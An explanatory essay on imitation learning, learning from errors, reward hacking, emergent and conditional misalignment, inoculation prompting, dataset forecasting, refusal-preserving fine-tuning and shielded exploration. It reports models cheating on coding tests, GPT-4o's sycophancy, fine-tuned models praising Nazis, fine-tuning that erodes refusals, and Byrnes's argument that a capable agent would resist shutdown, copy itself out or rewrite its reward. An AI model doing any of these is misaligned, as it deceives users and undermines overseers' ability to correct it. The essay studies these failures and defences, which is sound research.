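With the same numbers as before, the bound is 0.1u. If the expert can recover from any error at a total cost of u = 5, the bound is 0.5. If an error can ruin the whole task, u may be as large as 100 and the bound is 10 again, so practice with errors gives a better guarantee only when recovery is possible.

Comparing 10 with 0.1u makes DAgger look a little better than it is. In the first bound, ε is the error rate in situations the expert encounters, while in the second it is the error rate in situations the learner encounters, which are often harder. DAgger's full guarantee also includes a constant that doesn't grow with task length and requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT.

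Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A human demonstrated the steering. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovery. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and never fell after 15 rounds.

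In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned player often got stuck right up against an obstacle, where it had never seen the expert, and more demonstrations didn't help. DAgger players learned to get free because they had been stuck during training. They travelled an average of 2,980 units through stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The average rose to 3,030 when the expert controlled half the actions in the second round and a smaller share in each later round. Ross and colleagues suggest that, without the expert's help, the early policies had filled the data with examples of Mario stuck in the same place.

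The benefit was smaller in a handwriting task, where the program used its guess at one letter to help read the next. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong guess changes only one small part of the next input, since the image of the next letter stays the same.

A developer could also ask the expert to start some laps from the edge of the track, so that a driving system learns to recover without having made the error itself. But the developer would have to guess which errors the system will make, and few people would have thought to record a planner stuck against a wall. Running the system reveals the errors it actually makes, though this is acceptable only where those errors do little harm.

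### When copying the expert is enough

For years, researchers took the T² bound as a sign that imitation was unsuitable for long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that imitation can do much better under certain conditions. Its version of behaviour cloning uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining.

Their analysis counts runs of the task that contain an error, instead of counting individual errors. If one run in 1,000 contains any departure from the expert, and a departure can cost at most 100, the average extra cost is at most 0.1. If one *step* in 1,000 is a departure, as many as one run in ten may contain one, and the bound is 10. Earlier analyses had shown that the error rate per step falls as the number of demonstrations grows, then multiplied that rate by T twice. Foster and colleagues show that the error rate per run falls just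 as fast, so only one multiplication is needed. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that

extra cost ≤ 8R × ln(2M ÷ δ) ÷ n.

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward the task can give, M is the number of policies the learner could end up with, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With R = 100, a million possible policies and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 demonstrations bring the bound down to 1. If the task becomes twice as long and R doubles with it, the learner needs twice as many demonstrations, rather than four times as many, to keep the same bound.

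The guarantee holds only if the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. The learner must also use the same weights at every step, as language models do, because separate policies for each step would make M grow enormously with the length of the task. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed may again grow with the square of the task's length, but not when each action has only a limited effect on the final outcome.

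Foster and colleagues also prove that no method in which the learner consults the expert, including DAgger, can beat this kind of imitation on every problem that meets their conditions. In their experiments, an imitator learned to control a walking figure and to play an Atari game over 50 to 500 steps. Its shortfall relative to the expert stayed about the same as the walking task got longer, and shrank slightly as the game got longer. The shortfall grew with length when a small language model had to close sequences of brackets correctly, apparently because longer sequences required a more complicated policy.

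In all of these experiments, the imitator had the same type of network as the expert, so it could copy the expert. In the kart experiment, by contrast, the controller was a simple weighted sum of the colours in a shrunken image, which could hardly reproduce a person's driving. In the Mario experiment, the expert had full access to the game's internal state, while the learner saw only features of the screen. Language models are probably closer to these two cases, because people write with knowledge that never appears on the page.

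Compounding errors are therefore a weaker general argument for learning from experience than they once seemed. Imitation can succeed even on a long task if the learner can copy the expert and has enough demonstrations. The argument still applies to a learner that can't copy the expert perfectly, or that works in a world that has changed since the demonstrations. Foster and colleagues add two cases, which they admit are somewhat contrived. In one, a learner that can't master a complicated first step may be able to learn how to fix the result in the second step. In the other, exploring may lead the learner to a situation that the expert never visits but that shows what the expert is doing.

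### Wrong answers in a language model's training

A language model's output becomes part of its input, so an early slip in a calculation can spoil everything after it. A model trained on published solutions gets little practice at noticing a wrong step and going back, because those solutions usually leave out the author's false starts.

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2*, Ye and colleagues (2024) inserted wrong steps into the training text for artificial school mathematics problems, at rates from 0.1 to 0.5, and followed each one immediately with a correction. Models pretrained on this text solved problems more accurately than models pretrained on the same amount of error-free text. The researchers also masked the loss on the wrong steps to check whether the model would otherwise learn to make more errors.

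These models read about errors that a program had inserted. A companion paper, *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024), gives a reason to think that a model's own errors would be more informative. It reports that many of the mistakes were systematic rather than the result of chance in choosing the next word. They mainly arose when the model's internal activity wrongly marked a quantity as needed or as ready to calculate. Simple classifiers reading that activity could detect some mistakes before the model had written the first step of its solution. A model's own failed attempts would repeatedly contain this pattern, which random errors in a textbook would rarely match.

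Other results also suggest that the kind of error matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret (2025) that a model learns substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers. It also cites Tian and colleagues (2026), who found that training directly on failed reasoning improved performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The paper's own method trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning, then uses those answers to improve the main model. This still exposes the main model to another system's mistakes, but they are mistakes it might well have made itself.

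### Learning from failure without an answer

In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own errors and often learns only that they were errors. The effect of a penalty is easiest to see with one question and three possible answers. The model gives each answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. When training penalises an answer with probability p, the changes are

score of the penalised answer: −η(1 − p)
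score of every other answer: +η × (that answer's own probability).

Here η is the step size. Suppose the three answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the first is wrong, and η is 1, which is unrealistically large but makes the effect visible. After one penalty, the probabilities are 31.8%, 42.5% and 25.6%. Most of what the first answer lost went to the second because the model already preferred it to the third. If the third answer is correct, rewarding it directly raises its probability from 20% to 45.9% in one step. Penalties alone should therefore work well when the model's next guess is usually good, but slowly when the right answer is one it would hardly ever try.

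In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems by penalizing wrong answers without rewarding right ones. This often worked about as well as standard reinforcement learning. Rewarding only correct answers improved the models' first attempts but made their attempts less varied, so they gained less from being allowed many tries. The models already knew a good deal of mathematics from pretraining, which fits the arithmetic above. A fixed penalty also gives a signal when every attempt at a problem fails, while a comparison with the group average does not.

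An agent that operates software can learn from the results of its actions, even when nobody scores them. If it enters a date in the wrong format, for example, the website displays an error message. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes two ways to use such results. In *implicit world modelling*, the agent tries its own actions and learns to predict the situation that follows. In *self-reflection*, it compares the results of its own actions with the result of an expert's action and learns from written explanations of why the expert's choice was better.

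Both methods outperformed plain imitation in every setting tested and across different model sizes, without using rewards. The agents misused tools less often and put actions in a better order, and self-reflection often helped more when the errors were logical. All agents trained for the same number of steps, so longer training doesn't explain the improvement. But the imitating agents never found out what a wrong action leads to, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from making errors and how much came from having more varied information about the environment.

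| Method | Who makes the error | What the learner finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Usually nobody | The expert's action |
| Marked wrong answers | Another person or program | That the answer is wrong |
| Errors with corrections | Another person or program | What is wrong and what to do instead |
| DAgger | The learner | What the expert would do in the resulting situation |
| Penalties for failure | The learner | That the attempt failed |
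| Early experience | The learner | What happens after the action |

The source of the error and the information that comes with it both vary in this table, and most experiments change them together. To separate them, a developer could collect one model's wrong solutions and train copies of that model on them, giving some copies only a "wrong" label and others a full correction. The developer would then train further copies the same way on a different model's errors. If corrections helped equally in both cases, a model could learn to recover from mistakes by training on well-chosen prewritten examples, but if corrections to its own errors helped much more, it would need to train on its own attempts.

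The evidence so far concerns skills, such as driving, calculating and using software. It doesn't show that a model has to deceive someone to learn honesty. A learner's own errors help largely because they show where its ability fails, and a developer may be able to find weak points in a model's conduct by testing it without training it on the results.

### The general case for experience

All the bounds above compare the learner with an expert. A perfect score means that the learner does as well as the expert, but the bounds don't guarantee that it will do better. This limit is the basis of Silver and Sutton's strongest argument for learning from experience. They claim that developers have nearly exhausted what models can learn from human data in mathematics, programming and science, and that this data can't contain theorems or technologies nobody has discovered yet.

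Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started with around a hundred thousand proofs that people had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also point to AlphaZero, which found new strategies for chess and Go by playing against itself.

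Silver and Sutton think that feedback from people imposes a similar limit. In much of post-training, a person judges an answer without seeing the result of acting on it. A rater might reject an unusual recipe that would have made a wonderful cake, and the model would then learn to avoid it. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure consequences, such as a report from someone who ate the cake, a student's exam result or the measured strength of a new material. The agents they propose would also learn over months or years, act through software and instruments as well as conversation, and plan with a model of how their actions affect the world.

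The examples are strongest where a program can check success easily and almost perfectly. A proof checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, and a failed proof harms nobody. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning succeeded in simulations with precisely defined rewards but didn't extend to open-ended real-world problems. They expect this to change because agents can now combine general ability from human data with many real-world signals.

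To keep such agents under control, they suggest using a second network to calculate the reward. If a user said "improve my fitness", this network would combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a score. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the network, so that a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of independent learning. They hope this would correct a badly chosen reward in time, though they admit that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. They also expect the slowness of the physical world to offer some protection, since a drug trial takes time however clever the agent is. This protection would be much weaker for software and mathematics, as AlphaProof's hundred million proofs suggest.

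Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises the main objection, though he agrees that powerful future systems will probably learn in this way. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the proposed rewards would produce dangerous agents. An agent rewarded for its user's step count could attach the fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise under threat of death. Developers have dealt with smaller such failures by switching the system off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for quite a while. But he argues that an agent that plans well enough will treat being switched off as an obstacle, and may behave well until the developers can no longer stop it.

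Byrnes also argues that an agent can learn from experience exactly what upsets people without coming to care about it. Similarly, someone who watches a person wait in a queue learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but this gives them no reason to queue unless they already want ice cream. Most people have social instincts that make them care, and today's language models pick up much of their behaviour from human writing. He therefore counts a chatbot's apparent kindness as some evidence of real good conduct, but wouldn't say the same of an agent trained almost entirely by reward. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that open-ended independent learning would bring further severe problems.

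Byrnes offers an argument about future systems, not an experiment. Whether such agents would be callous by default, as he confidently expects, depends on how much of their behaviour comes from reward. Silver and Sutton's agents would start from human data and might keep some of the conduct they learned from it. Byrnes's argument about the limits of learning from mistakes is stronger. Agents of this type choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, and training corrects that estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan. That is good enough when the plan is a bad recipe, but too late when the plan is to copy itself onto an outside computer or to rewrite its own reward. In those cases, u in DAgger's analysis is as large as everything at stake.

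## When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Ross and colleagues assumed an expert who could always name the right action, and AlphaProof learned from a program that almost never accepts a bad proof. Few developers have feedback this reliable, and a system learns to treat any mistake that earns a reward as a success.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task that is too hard for it. Seven are honest and fail. The eighth cheats by printing the answer the test expects, and earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.125, so the cheating attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and each honest attempt has one of −0.125. Training pushes the model towards cheating and away from honest work. If three of the honest attempts had also passed, all four passing attempts would have had an advantage of 0.5. Training therefore reinforces cheating most on the hardest tasks, where nothing else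 earns a reward.

When a model earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend, researchers call it *reward hacking*. Automatic graders are easy to exploit because they check only what somebody thought to program. Feedback from people has different faults.

### Feedback from the public and from users

In March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where anyone could talk to it, and took it down within about a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Tay would also repeat a message on request, so some of the worst posts were repetition more than learning, and the case is weaker evidence of harmful learning than people often claim. Still, a developer whose system learns from strangers has to expect that some of them will deliberately try to make it worse.

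People who want good answers can mislead a model too. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed at pleasing people. They flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

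One cause of ChatGPT's increased sycophancy was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, explains that this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Training can teach the wrong lesson even when no single reward is absurd. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a fifth of the total, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If approval makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65, and training favours flattery.

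OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI report, the company had told testers to look at tone and style but not specifically at sycophancy. Some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users liked it in A/B tests, which compare people's reactions to different versions. Those tests probably had the same flaw as the reward, since both measured whether people liked an answer when they read it. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Silver and Sutton's plan to let a user's satisfaction adjust the reward would have the same problem unless it measured satisfaction much later.

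### From one bad habit to many

The flattering model learned roughly what the feedback rewarded, but training on one narrow fault can also produce faults that nobody rewarded. This is called *emergent misalignment*, and none of Tice and colleagues' pretraining mixtures prevented it. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models to answer programming requests with insecure code that the users hadn't asked for, without mentioning the flaws. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

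In the usual test, a model answers eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and another model judges many sampled answers to each. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts resembled the coding tasks. The effect varies a lot between models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and in one open model specialised in programming.

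Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. These models seemed normal on the standard questions. Since the code was the same in both cases, it can't explain the effect alone. The researchers suggested that the request removes any need to assume bad intentions. If nobody asked for the security hole, a model can predict it better by treating the assistant as malicious, and it will then treat the assistant as malicious in other conversations too.

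Malice may not be the whole explanation, though. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) got some of the same effect by training a model on replies that expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They think the model still associates these replies with ill will. It seems at least as likely that training on many kinds of strange behaviour can move a model away from its usual helpful character.

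Researchers made the insecure code dataset for the purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic instead studied models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. The models produced the bad examples themselves, and the reward reinforced them. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the cheating led to broader misalignment. Anthropic measured the misalignment with chat questions, *agentic* tasks (in which a model takes a series of actions on its own), and realistic sessions of its programming tool, Claude Code.

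Further training with human feedback on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment on the chat tests to zero, but up to 70% of the original effect remained on some of the agentic tests. A developer who tested only conversation would have concluded that the problem was gone. Telling the model during training that the cheating was allowed worked better, reducing misalignment by 75 to 90%. Anthropic has started doing this when it trains Claude.

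*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Misalignment rose at about the point where models began to cheat, and it didn't rise in runs where models never learned to cheat. Models whose training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable scored about the same as models that had never cheated. To see whether a belief could give the same protection, the researchers trained a model on artificial documents until it maintained, even in debate and under hostile questioning, that reward hacking is compatible with good conduct. This didn't prevent the misalignment, so a general belief about cheating apparently can't replace a training prompt that permits it.

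### Asking for the bad behaviour in training

This remedy is called *inoculation prompting*. Two teams developed it independently, learned of each other's work and published under the same name in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) started with programming problems that each included one test. Every solution in the training data cheated by returning the value the test expected.

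The developer adds to each problem a sentence asking for code that passes the given test but fails on other inputs, leaves the solutions unchanged, and trains the model on these altered pairs as usual. Once the model is in use, the developer omits that sentence and can add an instruction to write a general solution instead. If the method works, the model has learned to cheat only when asked, which is a form of obedience. An inoculation prompt like this needs only a description of the fault, whereas a control tag, which works similarly, needs a label for each example.

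Tan and colleagues explain the effect by noting that the bad reply is less surprising when the prompt asks for it. Suppose that before this training, the model would give the cheating solution with probability 0.01 for the plain problem and 0.5 when the prompt asks for it. The penalty is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, in the first case and about 0.7 in the second. The update to the weights is also smaller. If the model chooses among whole answers, training raises the score of the target answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that answer's probability. This is 0.99 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Because there is less to correct, training changes the model's general character less.

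Researchers trained a model on answers to school mathematics questions that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters, and it learned to do both. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the trained model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When they instead added a sentence about capitals, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Adding "You always speak in Spanish" to the prompts for the Spanish half alone produced a model that reliably answered in French.

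Wichers and colleagues tested four more practical cases:

| Training data | Unwanted lesson | Sentence added in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that fits one test | Cheating | Write code for this test only | With two of four sentences, the model did better than before training |
| Restaurant reviews where mentions of ambiance always go with high ratings | Rating by the mention of ambiance | Reviews about ambiance have higher ratings | The best sentence recovered most of the lost accuracy |
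| Mathematics chats where the user is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | The user's solution is correct | Most sentences of this kind reduced false agreement, usually with a small loss of skill |
| Persuasive but abusive forum replies | Abuse | Write a mean reply | Four of five sentences reduced abuse |

Tan and colleagues found that one sentence, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment for three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking and odd tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. For example, a model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code but mostly stopped behaving badly elsewhere.

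The wording has to describe the fault. A control sentence of similar length that only mentioned writing code did not reduce misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that sentences which drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. This supports the explanation based on surprise. The fifth case fits less well, because the base model never cheated when asked, yet training with the sentences still worked. Small changes of wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the method much less effective.

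Wichers and colleagues list other weaknesses. The developer has to know the fault in advance. In preliminary experiments, the protection sometimes weakened with longer training. Two of the six models they examined also became more willing to produce the unwanted behavior when asked, and one complied with harmful requests in general more often.

### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Training a model to misbehave on request still teaches it to misbehave, and the behavior may reappear when an ordinary prompt happens to resemble the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues tested this and call the result *conditional misalignment*.

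In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When asked its name in that format, a model trained without protection said "Hitler" in 31% of responses. The researchers then trained ten models with the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" added to the prompt. When the sentence was removed after training, seven of the ten gave that name in at most 1% of responses, though the method failed completely in one. When the sentence was restored, the rate was close to 100%. Some models also gave the name when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The differences were smaller on the general questions about misconduct, where misaligned answers fell from 11% to 6% and rose to 13% when the sentence was restored.

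Anthropic's results look much better than these, and Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons. Models in reinforcement learning train on their own answers, which they were already more likely to produce than another system's. To approximate this, the team trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt requesting them. With the training prompt restored, 21.6% of its answers to the general questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written its own. Models in Anthropic's training also reason in writing before they answer. In a similar trivia experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, the rate was 6.3% after training on answers alone and 3.1% when the training text included the reasoning, which presumably explained that the user wanted a wrong answer.

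Cheating on a test may also be less closely associated with evil in the pretraining text than Hitler is. All of these explanations are plausible. The team used only supervised fine-tuning, so nobody yet knows how much conditional misalignment remains after full reinforcement learning.

Other work from 2026 is consistent with this. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani in which the sentences that protected best were also the strongest triggers afterwards. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) refers to the published version of Tan and colleagues' paper by a more modest subtitle, in which the method "can reduce" a trait instead of suppressing it. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), researchers try to repair the problem by restoring the training sentence and teaching the inoculated model to answer as it would without that sentence, so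 that the trigger becomes part of the safety training.

### Removing the bad examples instead

The obvious alternative is to delete the bad examples. Full deletion leaves no trigger, because the model never learns the behaviour from them. In practice a filter misses some, and the rest of the dataset then dilutes what it missed. Dubiński and colleagues tested dilution along with two other treatments:

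| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chats | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

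In the second and third rows, the cue was only an instruction to format the answer like Python code. With this cue, some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up 5% of the data. If half of a dataset were insecure code and a filter removed nine-tenths of that code and nothing else, about 9% of the remaining data would still be insecure code. The third row is more encouraging than the researchers' general conclusion, since 0.41% is very low and came from only two of the eight questions, but Anthropic's experience on agentic tasks is a reason not to rely on this result.

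A filter may also fail because the bad examples look harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. No reader could have found anything wrong with the remaining sequences, but training on them could still make another model misaligned.

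Deletion also throws away whatever else the examples teach. Wichers and colleagues' cheating solutions were valid code, and their model probably learned format and syntax from them. The reviews and mathematics chats were correct answers with nothing to delete in any one of them, because the fault lay in the pattern across the whole set. Adding an inoculation prompt to good data did little harm, though it made one model worse at following instructions. A reasonable approach would be to delete examples that are clearly bad and have no other use, and to inoculate against a known fault that runs through useful data. The developer should then test the model with prompts resembling both the data and the inoculation prompt.

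In reinforcement learning, deletion means giving cheating attempts no reward, which requires a grader that can detect them. If the grader misses subtle cheating, training selects for it. A variant of inoculation, which Azarbal and colleagues call *recontextualisation*, partly avoids this problem. The model produces its answers under a prompt that discourages cheating, then trains on them as if the prompt had allowed it. The model cheats in fewer of its attempts, and it is trained to behave well even when the prompt allows cheating.

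### Forecasting what a dataset will teach

Deletion and inoculation both require the developer to know what the data will teach, and the recorder solos show that this can be hard to guess. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a dataset would teach a model before training. Each of their more than 5,000 questions names a model, a dataset and a failure, such as sycophancy or deception, and asks whether fine-tuning the model on the dataset would make the failure clearly more common.

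The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and checked for 16 kinds of failure. They tested for each kind with 200 multiple-choice questions that had one bad option, and the models answered each question 20 times. An increase in bad answers counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless training caused in the same model. The final test used the five most capable models and datasets that the forecaster hadn't seen, since a developer would want to predict the behaviour of a new model from older ones.

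Their forecaster combines four numbers. The first is how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs. To get the next two, a language model samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a report, and a second reading of the report scores how coherently the data pushes towards this failure and towards misbehaviour in general. The fourth is how often the model already picked the bad option. A simple formula turns them into a probability:

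probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z is a constant plus a weighted sum of the four numbers.

The main measure is the chance that the forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The forecaster scored 0.80, while leading language models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to predict their own behaviour scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. One leading model scored 0.79 when given the same four numbers as the forecaster, so most of the improvement came from collecting the right information.

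The forecaster isn't yet accurate enough to rely on. On a test with equal numbers of both outcomes, it was right 69.7% of the time. In the original test set, the failure appeared in about 22% of cases. If the forecaster is equally accurate on both outcomes, then in 100 cases from the original set it would catch about 15 of the 22 failures and raise about 24 false alarms. That might be good enough for deciding which datasets to examine more closely.

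Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which examples to delete from UltraChat, a public set of conversations that had already passed OpenAI's content checks. On the multiple-choice questions, training on the filtered data added the least misalignment for all four models tested, with one tie. But deleting the same number of examples at random sometimes did as well, and a test with longer, open conversations showed no clear benefit. The method is also limited in the reinforcement learning cases that started this discussion, because there is little to read before training except the tasks and the grader.

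### Keeping refusals during harmful training

Sometimes a company can't choose the training data, because customers pay to fine-tune its model on their own data. Tian, Li and colleagues designed a defence for this case called SafeHold (*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, 2026). They assumed that every example the customer submits might be harmful.

After fine-tuning on 300 pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers, three models complied with at least 96% of requests on one test of harmful code. Simple classifiers could still use the models' internal activity to separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. The models had kept the information needed to recognise harm but had stopped acting on it, much as reflections in pretraining had improved recognition without changing behaviour. In one model, training on general harmful requests weakened refusals to write malicious code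 more than training on examples of malicious code did, so a company that screened only for malicious code would have missed the more damaging dataset.

Many answers from this model after harmful training began with a refusal and then helped anyway. This happened with 22 of the 32 requests for which the model had given a refusal at least a 90% chance at the start. SafeHold therefore protects both the beginning of a refusal and the rest of it. The company prepares eight harmful requests and one standard refusal, and at every training step it minimises

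total penalty = customer's penalty + 0.6 × drift + 1.0 × refusal penalty.

The customer's penalty is the usual training loss on the submitted answers. Drift measures how much the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply to the eight requests differ from the original model's. The refusal penalty covers every word of the standard refusal.

Across five models and three tests of harmful code, undefended models complied with 95% of requests after training on the general harmful examples, up from 52% before any harmful training. With SafeHold they complied with 23%, compared with 47% for the best of five earlier defences. Compliance was 72% with the drift term alone and 43% with the refusal term alone, which suggests that both parts contribute. SafeHold also raised the average score on a programming test from 38% to 48% and kept refusals of harmless requests below 3%.

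These averages combine very different results. On one of the three tests, compliance was 6% for one model and 45% for another. Compliance also depended heavily on the weights in the formula. For one programming model, it averaged 70% with a weight of 0.5 on the refusal penalty, 35% with 1.0 and 59% with 2.0. A company would probably have to tune the weights for each model, and the best weights for one customer's data may not suit the next customer's.

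Tian and colleagues tested whether models refuse harmful requests, which is only part of behaving well. A model can also write insecure code, flatter users or cheat on a test when responding to ordinary requests that it should answer, and practice at refusing may do nothing to prevent this. The defence also works only while the company runs the training, so it can't protect open-weight models.

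## Blocking dangerous actions while a system learns

A reinforcement learner finds out which actions are harmful by taking them, and most methods make it try some actions at random to gather information. A robot learning to carry glasses will therefore break many of them. A heavy penalty for breakages doesn't prevent this, because the learner gets the penalty only after it breaks a glass. *Safe exploration* is the problem of letting a learner gather the experience it needs without accidents that people can't accept or undo.

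At each step of such a task, the learner is in some *state*, which includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position and what it is holding. The learner picks an *action*, which earns a reward and leads to a new state that often depends partly on chance.

A *shield* adds one component to this process. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, write it as a function of the state s and the action a:

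S(s, a) = 1 if the learner may take action a in state s, and 0 if it may not.

Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the shield blocks the first. The other two stay in the same ratio and rise to 60% and 40%. The learner can still make any mistake that the shield allows, as in the experiments on learning from one's own errors.

### Working out what to block

The simplest shields are built from a rule and a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot water tank. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and when a valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each time the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds to limit wear. Nobody knows exactly how the heater's energy use depends on the water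 level, so the learner has to find out.

To compute the shield, a program models the problem as a game between the learner and the environment. It first marks every state that breaks a rule. It then marks any state where every action the learner could take might lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield allows an action only if every possible response from the environment leads to an unmarked state. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the program computed a shield in less than a second.

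The resulting shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres the tank hasn't overflowed, but three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second could bring the level to 100. A check that only detected overflows would react too late. Between the limits, the learner can take any action. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only when, under the model, it could lead to an accident that no later action could guarantee to prevent.

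### Before the choice or after it

A developer can put the shield before or after the learner's choice of action. A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions at each step, and the learner chooses from the list. A *post-posed* shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. A preemptive shield needs a learning method that can handle a changing list of actions, while a post-posed shield works with any method, and even with a policy that no longer learns.

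When a shield replaces an action, the designer must decide what reward to assign to the learner's original choice. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalizing that choice or giving it the reward the replacement earned. With the second option, the learner may keep choosing unsafe actions indefinitely, which is harmless as long as the shield keeps replacing them. Neither option guarantees that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, so they say the shield must stay on after training.

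In their simulation of a car driving round a block, the unshielded learner was still crashing into walls at the end of training. The shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield enforced its rules about when to surface and made no difference to the score. None of their shielded learners did worse than the unshielded ones. One reason may be that a learner that doesn't crash gets more practice per attempt. In a maze of traps from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it kept going for about 47 steps and reached the exit.

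### What a blocked learner doesn't find out

Picture a corridor of three squares beside a cliff, with an exit after the third. In each square the learner can step forward or step over the edge. Every step costs 1, so its reward is −1. The learner keeps a *value* for each action in each square, which is its estimate of the total reward that will follow, and all the values start at 0. After each step it updates the value of the action it took:

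new value = old value + α × (reward + best value in the next square − old value).

Here α is a step size between 0 and 1, and "best value" covers only the actions the shield allows. With a preemptive shield, the learner can only walk forward. The value of stepping forward settles at −1 in the last square, −2 in the middle one and −3 in the first, because those are the true total rewards for walking from each square to the exit. The learner never steps over the edge, so it never updates the value of that action.

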